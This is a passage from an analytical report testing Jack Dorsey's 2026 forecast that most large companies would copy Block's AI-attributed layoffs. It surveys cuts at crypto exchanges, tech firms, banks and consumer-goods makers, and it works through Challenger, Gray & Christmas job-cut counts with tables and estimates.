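Gemini's founders wrote mostly about AI when they announced their cut, but they also said the exchange would leave Britain, the European Union and Australia, where it had found too few customers. Staff who served those markets would have lost their jobs regardless of AI. Gemini had employed about 1,100 people at its peak in 2022 and about half that by the end of 2025, so most of its shrinking came before the cut that the founders attributed to AI. It was also struggling to survive, whereas Block cut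 its staff in a year of record profits. By 10 April, Gemini had cut 30 percent of its workforce in 2026 and lost more than half its market value, according to Bloomberg's *Winklevoss Twins' $330 Million Gemini Loans in Focus After Rout* (2026). People inside the company were discussing whether the twins should forgive the loans they had made to it.

Crypto.com, a Singapore-based exchange, cut about 12 percent of its staff on 19 March. It said it was building AI into its whole business and could therefore manage with fewer people, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto.com Cuts 12% of Staff and Pins Job Losses on AI Push* (2026). Kris Marszalek, the chief executive, added on X that "companies that do not make this pivot immediately will fail." Of the announcements that followed Dorsey's letter, this one most clearly gave his reason, AI, and no other.

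Nobody outside Crypto.com seems sure how many jobs it cut. Bloomberg, citing The Straits Times, reports roughly 180, which implies a workforce of about 1,500. BeInCrypto (2026) estimates roughly 480, based on a workforce of over 4,000. The 12% figure is safer to use than either number because it comes from the company.

Marszalek did not blame the market, but Crypto.com had cut jobs in bad markets before. According to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2026), it dismissed about 5 percent of its staff in 2022 and another 20 percent in 2023. No one attributed those cuts to AI. A third round of 12 percent during another slump is roughly what one would expect from the company's history.

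Coinbase, the largest American exchange, was more open about the market when it cut about 14 percent of its staff, or nearly 700 people, on 5 May. Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) reproduces chief executive Brian Armstrong's full message to employees. Armstrong wrote that the market was down and Coinbase needed to lower its costs. He also wrote that over the past year he had watched engineers use AI to finish in days what used to take a team weeks, and that people without technical jobs were now shipping code.

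Armstrong's new structure resembles Block's more closely than any other company's does. Coinbase will have at most five layers below its chief executive and chief operating officer, and some leaders will have 15 or more people reporting to them. He abolished "pure managers" and requires every leader to be a player-coach who also does the team's work. Small teams called "AI-native pods" will direct large numbers of AI agents, and in some pods one person will do the work of an engineer, a designer and a product manager. Armstrong wrote that he was "rebuilding Coinbase as an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it".

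Armstrong sent this five weeks after Dorsey and Botha published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, which also calls for player-coaches. Coinbase probably borrowed from Block, because it calls itself "an intelligence" as well. The term "player-coach" alone would be weak evidence, since managers have used it for decades. Armstrong made a forecast too, though unlike Dorsey he set no date. He wrote that AI had brought an inflection point "not just for Coinbase, but for every company", and that the biggest risk was to do nothing.

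Coinbase's limit of five layers is a much smaller change than its wide teams and the end of full-time management. The company had about 4,900 employees before the layoffs and about 4,200 after. A company of that size fits into five layers if each manager has slightly more than five direct reports, which is well within the three to eight that Dorsey and Botha describe as normal. If every manager had 15 direct reports, three layers would be almost enough.

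Fortune (2026) describes the flatter structure as the main motive for Coinbase's layoffs and the crypto downturn as only part of the explanation, but Coinbase's finances suggest the downturn played a larger role. The company lost $667 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026) from The Block, a crypto news site unrelated to Dorsey's company. Coinbase had also laid off 18 percent of its staff in June 2022 and 20 percent in January 2023, when the market was falling and AI could not yet do much of an engineer's work. A slump is therefore enough to explain the 14 percent cut in 2026, though Armstrong's account of AI better explains why he would also get rid of pure managers.

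Kraken, another American exchange, cut about 150 of its roughly 3,000 employees, or 5 percent, in the same month. Blockhead's *Kraken Parent Payward Cuts 150 Jobs After AI Deployment* (2026) attributes the cuts to AI tools that had made the company more efficient, but it relies on unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Kraken declined to discuss the layoffs, saying only that it regularly reviews its structure, so strictly speaking this is not an AI-attributed layoff. Kraken also postponed its public share offering until 2027. *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists Robinhood, an app for trading shares and digital currencies, among companies with AI-driven cuts.

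FalconX, a digital currency broker, cut 10 percent of its staff in August, including about half of its Singapore office. The Straits Times' *FalconX layoffs amid crypto slump* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company was preparing for a long downturn, with no mention of AI. The newspaper also treats the earlier cuts at Crypto.com, Coinbase and Gemini as responses to the same downturn. If the slump alone led FalconX to cut 10 percent, AI might account for only two percentage points of the 12 percent cut at Crypto.com and four of the 14 percent at Coinbase. This estimate is crude because the companies have different customers and started with different amounts of slack, but it is hard to justify attributing all of these cuts to AI.

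A recovery in crypto prices would be a better test. After earlier slumps, the exchanges have tended to hire back as many people as they let go. If they do so again, the cuts were temporary savings. The exchanges will have made the kind of structural change Dorsey predicted only if they stay small after trading recovers.

### The October cuts, and companies that kept hiring

Eight months after Dorsey's letter, technology companies were still cutting jobs, but fewer of them mentioned AI. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) lists eBay, Netflix and the video-game maker Electronic Arts among those that made cuts in October. The Indian broadcaster NDTV Profit counted just over 5,000 technology job cuts made or planned that month, less than a third of what Amazon alone had announced in January. Companies attributed the cuts to changes of strategy, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans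 and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026).

At the pace the prediction requires, about 20 companies in the S&P 500 would have copied Block's cuts in October. Not all of them had to be technology companies, which make up only part of the index. But technology companies would be expected to go first, because they were best placed to do what Block had done: they had engineers to spare, and AI tools work best on code.

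Some technology companies chose to slow their hiring. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* lists Shopify, which provides software for online shops, with Block, Coinbase and Pinterest as companies that tied cuts or restructurings to AI. Shopify's best-known step was an April 2025 rule that teams must show why AI cannot do a job before they ask for more people. Such a rule can shrink a company slowly as people leave. It also lets managers find out which jobs AI can do before anyone loses one, and they can quickly drop the rule if AI can do less than they hoped.

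IBM said it was tripling its entry-level hiring for work on AI and cloud computing, even after recent layoffs, according to Сизов. People often expect AI to replace junior staff first, so IBM's managers must have seen the tools differently, or at least worried about where they would find experienced staff in ten years. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI models other companies cite when they cut jobs, were also hiring quickly and taking on some of the people laid off by other technology companies.

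Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, had partly changed its mind about using AI for customer service before Dorsey made his prediction. It had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, but in 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, but it kept using AI and did not return to its old size. The problems took more than a year to emerge, and companies that cut jobs in the spring of 2026 had not yet had that long to discover any mistakes.

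### How close the others came to Block

Since February, some companies have moved in the direction Dorsey predicted. Coinbase copied much of Block's structure, and Crypto.com gave nearly the same reason for its cut. Atlassian and Meta wanted money for AI at least as much as they wanted a smaller team. None of the companies described here, before or after the letter, cut as large a share of its staff as Block did.

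This list does not show what proportion of companies followed Block, because it omits companies that made no cuts and so had nothing to announce, and those would count against Dorsey's prediction. Five of the listed companies also would not count toward the 251 needed for a majority of the S&P 500, because they are not in the index. Crypto.com, Kraken and FalconX are private, WiseTech trades on the Australian stock exchange, and monday.com is Israeli.

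Duarte found 37 companies, across all industries and several countries, with AI-related cuts between January and the start of October. He looks for big, well-publicised announcements and has surely missed some. But he would have to have missed more than 200 others for the middle reading of the forecast to be true already, even if all 37 were in the S&P 500 and acted for Dorsey's reasons.

The announcements are also weak evidence of the companies' motives. Axios found that Block, Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify do not appear to have given investors concrete figures on AI's effect on productivity before announcing their changes. Block published its first such figure, on code per engineer, on the day of the layoffs. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Axios that such figures are one way to tell real replacement from a story executives have put together. Without them, outsiders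 have only the companies' own explanations, and Atlassian, monday.com and Coinbase each cited something else alongside AI.

The table compares each company's cut with Block's 40 percent. The shares for Amazon, Oracle, Cisco and Salesforce are estimates based on approximate staff numbers. Oracle's figure covers several months of cuts, and WiseTech's covers two years.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Jobs | Share of staff | How many times deeper Block's cut was |
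|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January | 16,000 | About 1% (just under 5% of office staff) | 40 (9 for office staff) |
| Pinterest | January | | Under 15% | Over 2.7 |
| ASML | January | 1,700 | 3.8% | 11 |
| Gemini | 5 February | | About 25%, later 30% | 1.6, later 1.3 |
| WiseTech | Late February | About 2,000 | Almost 30% | 1.4 |
| **Block** | **26 February** | **Over 4,000** | **About 40%** | |
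| Atlassian | 11 March | About 1,600 | 10% | 4 |
| Crypto.com | 19 March | 180 or 480 | 12% | 3.3 |
| Meta | April | About 8,000 | 10% | 4 |
| Coinbase | 5 May | Nearly 700 | 14% | 2.9 |
| Freshworks | May | About 500 | 11% | 3.6 |
| Kraken | May | About 150 | 5% | 8 |
| monday.com | July | Just over 600 | 20% | 2 |
| Oracle | January to August | 25,254 | About 16% | 2.5 |
| Cisco | By August | 4,000 | Just under 5% | 9 |
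| FalconX | August | | 10% | 4 |
| Salesforce | August | 133 | Under 0.2% | Over 200 |

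## Banks, insurers and consumer-goods companies

Technology companies alone can't make Dorsey's forecast come true, because by the usual classification they make up fewer than 100 of the companies in the S&P 500. Even if all of them copied Block, at least 150 companies in other industries would have to do the same for a majority to have done so. Banks, insurers and makers of household goods are also a harder test of his thesis than software companies, because most of their employees check customers' identities, settle claims, run packing lines or do other work that isn't coding.

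### Plans older than Dorsey's letter

Several banks had named AI as a reason for cutting jobs before February 2026. In autumn 2025 the Dutch bank ING said nearly 1,000 positions were at risk from digitalisation, AI and other changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025). That was under 2 percent of its roughly 60,000 staff. ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, announced a plan that November to cut 5,200 jobs, almost a quarter of its workforce, by 2028. Goldman Sachs had warned in October of slower hiring and a limited reduction in roles but gave no number, according to Mawson's *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs* (2026).

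DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said in early 2025 that AI would let it manage with about 10 percent fewer people within three years. The cuts would be to temporary and contract posts, which DBS planned to let lapse as projects ended. 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), a Chinese report on AI and bank jobs, nevertheless describes DBS as the first big Asian bank to announce large AI layoffs.

The same report lists Citigroup's plan to cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026 among the signs that AI is spreading fear through banking. AI had little to do with that plan, which Citigroup announced in January 2024 during a reorganisation in which chief executive Jane Fraser cut the layers of management from 13 to eight. The reorganisation was the kind of structural change Dorsey later predicted, at a company more than twenty times the size of Block. Banks that finish such plans in 2026 may appear to be following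 Dorsey, even though they made the plans before his prediction.

### Standard Chartered's plan for 2030

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, came closest to repeating Dorsey's reasoning. On 19 May, 12 weeks after his letter, it told investors in Hong Kong that it would cut more than 15 percent of its back-office roles, in departments such as human resources, risk and compliance, by 2030. The bank had 52,271 people in these roles at the end of 2025, according to Retail Banker International, so the cut would be more than 7,800 jobs.

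Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, said the bank had "job role reductions in favour of the machines" but no job losses (The Next Web, 2026). He denied that this was cost-cutting and said the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with financial and investment capital (Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026)). Like Block, Standard Chartered was doing well. It had met its 2026 financial targets a year early, according to AJ Bell's *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage*, and it wanted to raise income per employee by about 20 percent by 2028.

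The phrase about human capital caused an uproar. Winters told staff in a memo the next day that the media had taken his remarks out of context (Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026)). Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the remarks disturbing, and Hong Kong's banking regulator asked the bank whether it was using AI as a cover for layoffs. Winters apologised for upsetting colleagues but kept the target.

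Standard Chartered's 15 percent target requires only a small cut each year. Spread evenly over the five years from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, 7,840 jobs is about 1,570 a year, or 3 percent of the back office. Over four years, it is almost 2,000 a year, or just under 4 percent. If one in ten back-office employees resigns or retires each year, which would be ordinary for a large bank, about 5,200 jobs will fall vacant annually. The bank could then reach its target without dismissing anyone by leaving three or four of every ten vacancies unfilled.

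Some dismissals are likely, because the people who leave don't always hold the jobs that the software can do. A bank can avoid some of these dismissals by moving staff to other jobs, and Fintech News Singapore reports that Standard Chartered will retrain some affected staff for other roles.

Block could not have met its own timetable with this method. If it had stopped hiring and lost a tenth of its people each year, it would have needed nearly five years to shrink from 10,000 to 6,000. Dismissing 4,000 people at once brought the savings forward by years, but Block had to pay severance and risked losing people whose work turned out to matter. A company that relies on resignations avoids most of the severance but has less control over who goes, and good employees usually find it easiest to leave.

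In November, Winters told a conference in Hong Kong that Standard Chartered had about 100,000 people, the same number as when he joined 11 years earlier, although it had automated about 25,000 jobs in that time and created others in their place. That is almost 2,300 jobs a year, which is faster than the average pace of the plan he announced in May. The plan will differ from the past only if the bank stops creating new jobs to replace those it cuts. The plan's target covers only back-office jobs, so Standard Chartered could meet it and still employ 100,000 people in 2030.

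### Barclays cuts within the year

The British bank Barclays acted faster, saying on 22 October that it was cutting about 5,000 jobs, or 5 percent of its workforce. It had already cut 1,000 and would cut the other 4,000 before the end of the year, according to MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026). Barclays said it wanted to "structurally reduce the cost base" and free money for investment, according to The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026). Its quarterly profit before tax was up 12 percent.

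About 60 percent of the restructuring concerned support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", said Anna Cross, the bank's finance director. She also said that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10 percent in a year, and that staffing changes had cut the number of employees per branch by about the same proportion. These figures are more useful than a general claim about AI, but only the remark about developers clearly concerns it.

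When reporters asked how many of the cuts came directly from AI, Barclays chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan said that investment in technology and simpler processes was driving "the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. He called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The trade union Unite accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, since the bank was also reducing costs and replacing old technology (Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*).

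Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 (Fortune, 2024), when AI could do very little of a bank's work, which supports Maple. A cut of this size every few years seems normal for Barclays, so AI may have had less effect on how many jobs the bank cut than on which ones, with more developers losing theirs.

### HSBC and the American banks

HSBC, the largest bank in Europe, has been shrinking its workforce without saying much about AI. *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條, reports that the bank's headcount fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026. HSBC attributed this to simplifying its structure. The fall was about 10 percent in Britain and 2 to 3 percent across the whole bank, which employs somewhat over 200,000 people.

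HSBC's British wealth business faces a deeper cut than Block made. According to Cameron, Bloomberg reported in October that the bank would remove roughly half of the management and specialist positions there and 70 percent of the financial advisers. Bloomberg's sources, people familiar with the plans, linked the cuts to using AI to serve well-off customers. If they are right, HSBC resembles Salesforce, with a deep cut in one department and a small one overall.

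In the United States, Wells Fargo and Bank of America said their headcounts would fall in 2026. Wells Fargo had already shrunk by almost a quarter, from about 275,000 people in 2019 to about 210,000 at the end of 2025, mostly before AI tools were good enough to explain the fall. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase has said AI will "eliminate jobs", and Fraser expects that Citigroup will no longer need some roles (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna varnar*). These remarks count towards the loose reading of Dorsey's forecast, but they don't commit either bank to a number or a date. Colliander also reports the consultancy Accenture's opposing view that AI could help banks grow.

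*AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that by July some banks had frozen hiring in certain areas as they brought in AI. Hiring freezes produce no layoff announcements. MarketWatch describes similar accounts from outside banking in the Federal Reserve's October survey of business conditions. Five of the Fed's 12 districts reported that some firms had used AI to raise productivity and had then let staff numbers drift down, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs.

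Even the most pessimistic widely quoted forecast for banking is for a slow decline in jobs. In late 2025, Morgan Stanley analysts warned that European banks could lose more than 200,000 jobs over five years, an average of about 40,000 a year, or roughly 2 percent of the staff of the banks they studied.

### Why banks move slowly

Regulation is one reason banks are cautious about replacing staff with software. If software misses a money launderer, the authorities will fine the bank, not the software supplier, so a careful bank keeps people checking the software until it has good evidence that they are no longer needed. In 2019 Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion to American and British authorities over sanctions breaches and weak controls against money laundering. Risk and compliance are among the departments it now plans to shrink. American regulators fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020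 for poor risk management and data, and another $136 million in 2024 for fixing the problems too slowly. A bank with that record would struggle to dismiss two-fifths of its risk staff in three weeks.

Old computer systems are a further obstacle. Many large banks still keep their accounts on mainframe programs that are decades old, and mergers have left some with several versions of the same system. An AI agent can't answer a question about a customer's mortgage if separate databases hold conflicting records. Venkatakrishnan's cake metaphor refers to this problem, since Barclays had to standardise its data and simplify its processes before AI could do much with them. Block, founded in 2009, had far less of this work to do.

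Labour law can delay job cuts by weeks or months, but it doesn't explain a deadline of 2030. A British employer that plans 100 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff for at least 45 days before the first dismissal. Dutch companies must ask their works council, a body elected by employees, for advice on a large reorganisation. Big employers in the United States generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, which explains even less about the slow pace at Wells Fargo.

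Block, too, is a regulated financial company, so regulation doesn't make a fast, deep cut impossible. The banks may also be moving slowly because AI can't yet do most of the work, or because normal departures let them shrink cheaply and without conflict. Either explanation would weaken Dorsey's forecast. His thesis would still hold if the banks only needed more time, but he predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year.

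### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank change course

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the clearest retreat. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new AI voice bot was reducing calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, apologised and let the 45 keep their jobs. It kept expanding its use of AI elsewhere.

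The case involved only 45 people out of about 50,000, so it is weak evidence about AI in banking as a whole, but it shows how a bank can misread its own data. The bot may well have handled thousands of calls, but staffing needs depended on how many calls were left for staff to answer.

Klarna also went back to hiring people for customer service in 2025, but its workforce still shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900 in late 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. That is a larger share than Block cut, and Klarna credits AI with much of the reduction. This is the best evidence in finance for Dorsey's thesis, but the reduction took three years, and Klarna, like Block, is a young company that writes its own software.

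Gradual cuts also make mistakes harder for outsiders to spot. Commonwealth Bank had to reverse its decision publicly because it had 45 specific people to reinstate. A bank that leaves too many vacancies open can later fill them without anyone reporting a reversal.

### Procter & Gamble, British American Tobacco and Allstate

In the second half of 2026, job cuts attributed to AI spread further beyond technology. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American count of announced job cuts, reports that most of the companies citing AI in November were outside technology. It names Procter & Gamble and Allstate.

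Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American maker of Pampers and Gillette, said at an investor day on 19 November that it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its jobs in product supply, which covers manufacturing and logistics, by 2030. The target includes contractors, and the cuts will come as P&G automates more of its supply chain (Dow Jones' *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026)). P&G did not say how many jobs this meant. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, estimates 10,000 to 15,000, because 49 percent of the company's 104,000 employees work in manufacturing, according to its annual report. An earlier P&G filing put the number of employees in the affected areas at 52,000, according to the Austrian magazine trend, in *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), and that number gives almost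 the same range. The true figure could differ, because the employee counts exclude contractors.

P&G attributed its job cuts to automation, which is a broader term than AI. Luc Reynaert, who runs product supply, described a network that senses demand and adjusts itself, which probably involves some AI. But robots and conveyor belts have been replacing factory workers for generations, and a company that buys more of them has not necessarily reached Dorsey's conclusion. P&G's plan is mostly about how it makes and moves nappies and razors, rather than how its office staff work together.

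Cost pressure is another plausible motive. P&G expects higher commodity prices to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion this financial year. It is looking for up to $10 billion in savings by 2030. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of that would be new efficiency and how much would only offset higher energy and freight costs. P&G had also announced in June 2025 that it would cut up to 7,000 office and other non-manufacturing jobs within two years. Those jobs are much closer to the ones Dorsey had in mind, but P&G announced the cuts eight months before his prediction.

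British American Tobacco announced 5,500 job cuts in June 2026, about a tenth of its staff, in an overhaul that Mawson describes as AI-driven. It is also outsourcing another 3,500 roles. Those outsourced roles are not evidence that a smaller team can do more, because people at the supplier still do the work.

Allstate, one of the largest American home and car insurers, has so far said more about its technology than about its staff. Its chief executive, Tom Wilson, told investors in November that ALLIE, its AI assistant, now handles millions of service calls and will gain more abilities in early 2027 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026)). The company is also planning a personal AI agent for customers (Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026)). 中财网 reports that Allstate intends to reduce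 its workforce as part of an AI efficiency programme, but gives neither a number nor a date. The automated calls could replace a great many call-centre workers, or far fewer if most are simple requests that used to take a minute each.

### Similar changes, but over several years

The table compares these plans with Block's, showing each cut as a share of the company's total staff. Several shares are based on approximate headcounts. The last column spreads each cut evenly over the period of the plan.

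| Company | Announced | Jobs | Share of all staff | Deadline | Average share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | January 2024 | 20,000 | About 8% | End of 2026 | Just under 3% |
| ABN AMRO | November 2025 | 5,200 | Almost 25% | 2028 | About 6% |
| **Block** | **February 2026** | **Over 4,000** | **About 40%** | **Mid-2026** | **About 40%, in one cut** |
| Standard Chartered | May 2026 | Over 7,800 | About 8% | 2030 | 1.6% |
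| Barclays | October 2026 | 5,000 | 5% | End of 2026 | 5% |
| Procter & Gamble | November 2026 | 10,000 to 15,000 (estimate) | 10% to 14% | 2030 | 2.5% to 3.5% |

Most of these plans are structural, meaning the companies don't intend to hire the people back. But the cuts are much shallower than Block's, and only Barclays both announced its plan after February and set a deadline within Dorsey's year. If they cut at an even pace, Standard Chartered will have removed fewer than 2 percent of its jobs by 26 February 2027, and P&G no more than about 1,000 of its 104,000.

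The middle reading is more favorable to Dorsey because it accepts a cut of any size. Standard Chartered and British American Tobacco meet it, as does Barclays if the icing counts as a reason, but all three have their main listing in London and are not in the S&P 500. P&G and Allstate are in the index but are doubtful cases, because P&G spoke mainly of automation and the size of Allstate's cut is still unknown.

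## Counts of announced job cuts

Counting all announced layoffs gives a better idea of how common AI-attributed cuts are than listing the well-publicised ones. The most widely quoted count in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts between January and November 2026 and gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of them, or about 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

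### How Challenger counts

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce, using company statements, press reports and the mass-layoff notices that employers file with state labour departments. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges and publishes guides to economic statistics, warns that an announced cut can mean closing an unfilled position or dropping a plan to hire.

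When an employer announces job cuts spread over several years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the announced figure, according to its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). A plan to cut 10,000 jobs by 2030 can therefore add 10,000 to a single month's total, even if nobody leaves that year.

Challenger counts each job cut under one reason. Its table for the first eight months of 2026 has more than two dozen categories, and their counts add up exactly to the total. But many employers give more than one reason. Coinbase blamed both the crypto market and AI for its layoffs in May, so Challenger had to pick one or divide the jobs between them. Challenger attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February combined, so it can't have counted all of Amazon's 16,000 January cuts under AI, although Duarte includes them in his list of AI-driven layoffs.

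Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. In its *Challenger Report* (2026) for July, the firm counted a 7 percent staff reduction at Visa, the card network, under AI. Visa had announced the cuts as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Cuts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, were harder to classify. Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers that blame new technology and only allude to AI.

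Challenger counted 20,219 "possibly AI" cuts in 2025, but only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. Employers may now be naming AI where they previously only hinted at it, or Challenger may have become more willing to count borderline cases as AI. Either change would inflate the apparent growth in AI-attributed layoffs. The reported increase is 160 percent, from 54,694 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 142,393. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to the 2025 figure lowers the increase to about 90 percent, which is still large.

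### A spring peak, then a jump in November

| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
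| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Total** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

All the figures come from Challenger. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page that also carries later news, gives the AI figure for March, and CME Group (2026) gives the AI figure for April. CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) gives the total for September. Subtracting the other months' AI figures from the year's AI total gives the AI figure for September.

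Block announced its cut two days before the end of February. If Challenger attributed all 4,000 jobs to AI, Block accounted for about 85 percent of that month's AI-attributed cuts. AI-attributed cuts then rose for three months. May's 38,579 was the highest since Challenger began tracking AI, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026), and technology companies announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons that month. The rise is what one would expect if companies were following Block, but AI-attributed cuts then fell almost every month until October, when they were 3 percent of the total.

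November's rise came largely from outside technology. Technology companies announced 6,949 job cuts that month and insurers announced 5,711 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Even if employers attributed all of these to AI, more than 8,300 AI-attributed cuts must have come from other industries.

Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Many of them were probably at P&G, which announced its product-supply cuts that month. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, had the most cuts of any state, with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. *Human Resources Director* reports that P&G named AI among its reasons, although the company spoke mainly of automation.

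Sellers estimated P&G's cut at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs. If Challenger used a figure in that range and attributed all of it to AI, P&G accounts for 50 to 70 percent of November's AI total. Without P&G, that total would have been close to July's or lower.

The insurers' 5,711 cuts were a record for their industry, slightly above the number they announced in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the difference in November was "who is citing it", meaning that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI. This modestly supports Dorsey's forecast, which can't come true unless companies outside technology also make AI job cuts. But other large industries have hardly begun to blame AI. By July, the firm had recorded only one AI-attributed cut in health care since it began tracking such cuts, of 39 jobs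 at a Californian telehealth company.

A high count in one month is a poor guide to the next month's count. In October 2025 employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI, well over half the total for the year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). The figure fell to 6,280 in November and 142 in December. A few large employers can raise or lower the AI figure by tens of thousands, so neither the low counts in autumn 2026 nor the November jump is good evidence of a trend.

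### A larger share of fewer layoffs

Announced job cuts fell by 41 percent, from 1,170,821 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026, while AI's share of them rose from under 5 percent to 21 percent. Part of that rise occurred because cuts for all other reasons fell by about half, from roughly 1,116,000 to 550,000. If the number of AI-attributed cuts had not changed, AI's share would still have nearly doubled, to 9 percent. The remaining 12 percentage points come from an increase in the number of cuts that employers blamed on AI.

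Most of the fall in other cuts was in government. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, known as DOGE, was the leading reason for announced layoffs, with 293,753 among federal workers and contractors, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Nothing similar happened in 2026. Announced cuts outside government fell only 15 percent in the first eight months from a year earlier, so the 41 percent fall overstates the decline in cuts at private companies.

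Some employers may also now cite AI for job cuts they would once have called restructuring. Employers attributed about 11,700 cuts a month to restructuring in the first 11 months of 2025, but only about 9,200 a month from January to August 2026. That drop could also have happened because fewer companies were restructuring.

The fall in the total is evidence against the strict reading of Dorsey's forecast, which requires cuts on Block's scale. If 250 other S&P 500 companies had each cut 4,000 jobs, as Block did, they alone would have cut a million. Most companies in the index employ more people than Block did, so cutting two-fifths of their staff would usually mean more than 4,000 jobs each. US employers announced fewer than 700,000 cuts for all reasons in 11 months, including about 140,000 attributed to AI.

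### How many companies is 142,393 jobs?

In Challenger's reports, the number of "job cut announcements" for which employers cited AI is a count of jobs, though it sounds like a count of companies. Dividing it by the average number of jobs each company cut gives the number of companies.

If companies cut an average of 100 jobs each, 142,393 AI-attributed job cuts would mean about 1,400 companies, or one in 4,200 of the roughly six million US employer firms. The average is uncertain, but even if each company had cut only one job, 2.4 percent of firms would have made such cuts, far short of a majority.

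A few very large announcements lower the estimated number of companies further. Oracle, P&G, Meta, Block and Cisco together announced about 54,000 cuts in 2026, using the midpoint of the estimate for P&G. If Challenger attributed all of these cuts to AI, the five companies would account for 38 percent of the jobs in its AI count, leaving about 88,600 for all other companies. The last column of the table shows the number of companies in that case, with the average applied only to the others.

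| Average jobs cut per company | Companies | Share of all US employer firms | Companies if five giants cut 54,000 of the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142,393 | 2.4% | About 88,600 |
| 10 | About 14,200 | 0.24% | About 8,900 |
| 50 | About 2,850 | 0.05% | About 1,780 |
| 100 | About 1,420 | 0.02% | About 890 |
| 500 | About 285 | 0.005% | About 180 |
| 1,000 | About 140 | 0.002% | About 95 |

Data from the technology industry give a rough idea of the true average number of job cuts per company. Layoffs.fyi, a website that the entrepreneur Roger Lee started in 2020, listed about 122,500 layoffs at 257 technology companies in 2025, or nearly 480 each. At that average, Challenger's AI figure would represent about 300 companies. That is probably more accurate than 1,400, because small layoffs often go unreported and employers that explain their cuts publicly tend to be large.

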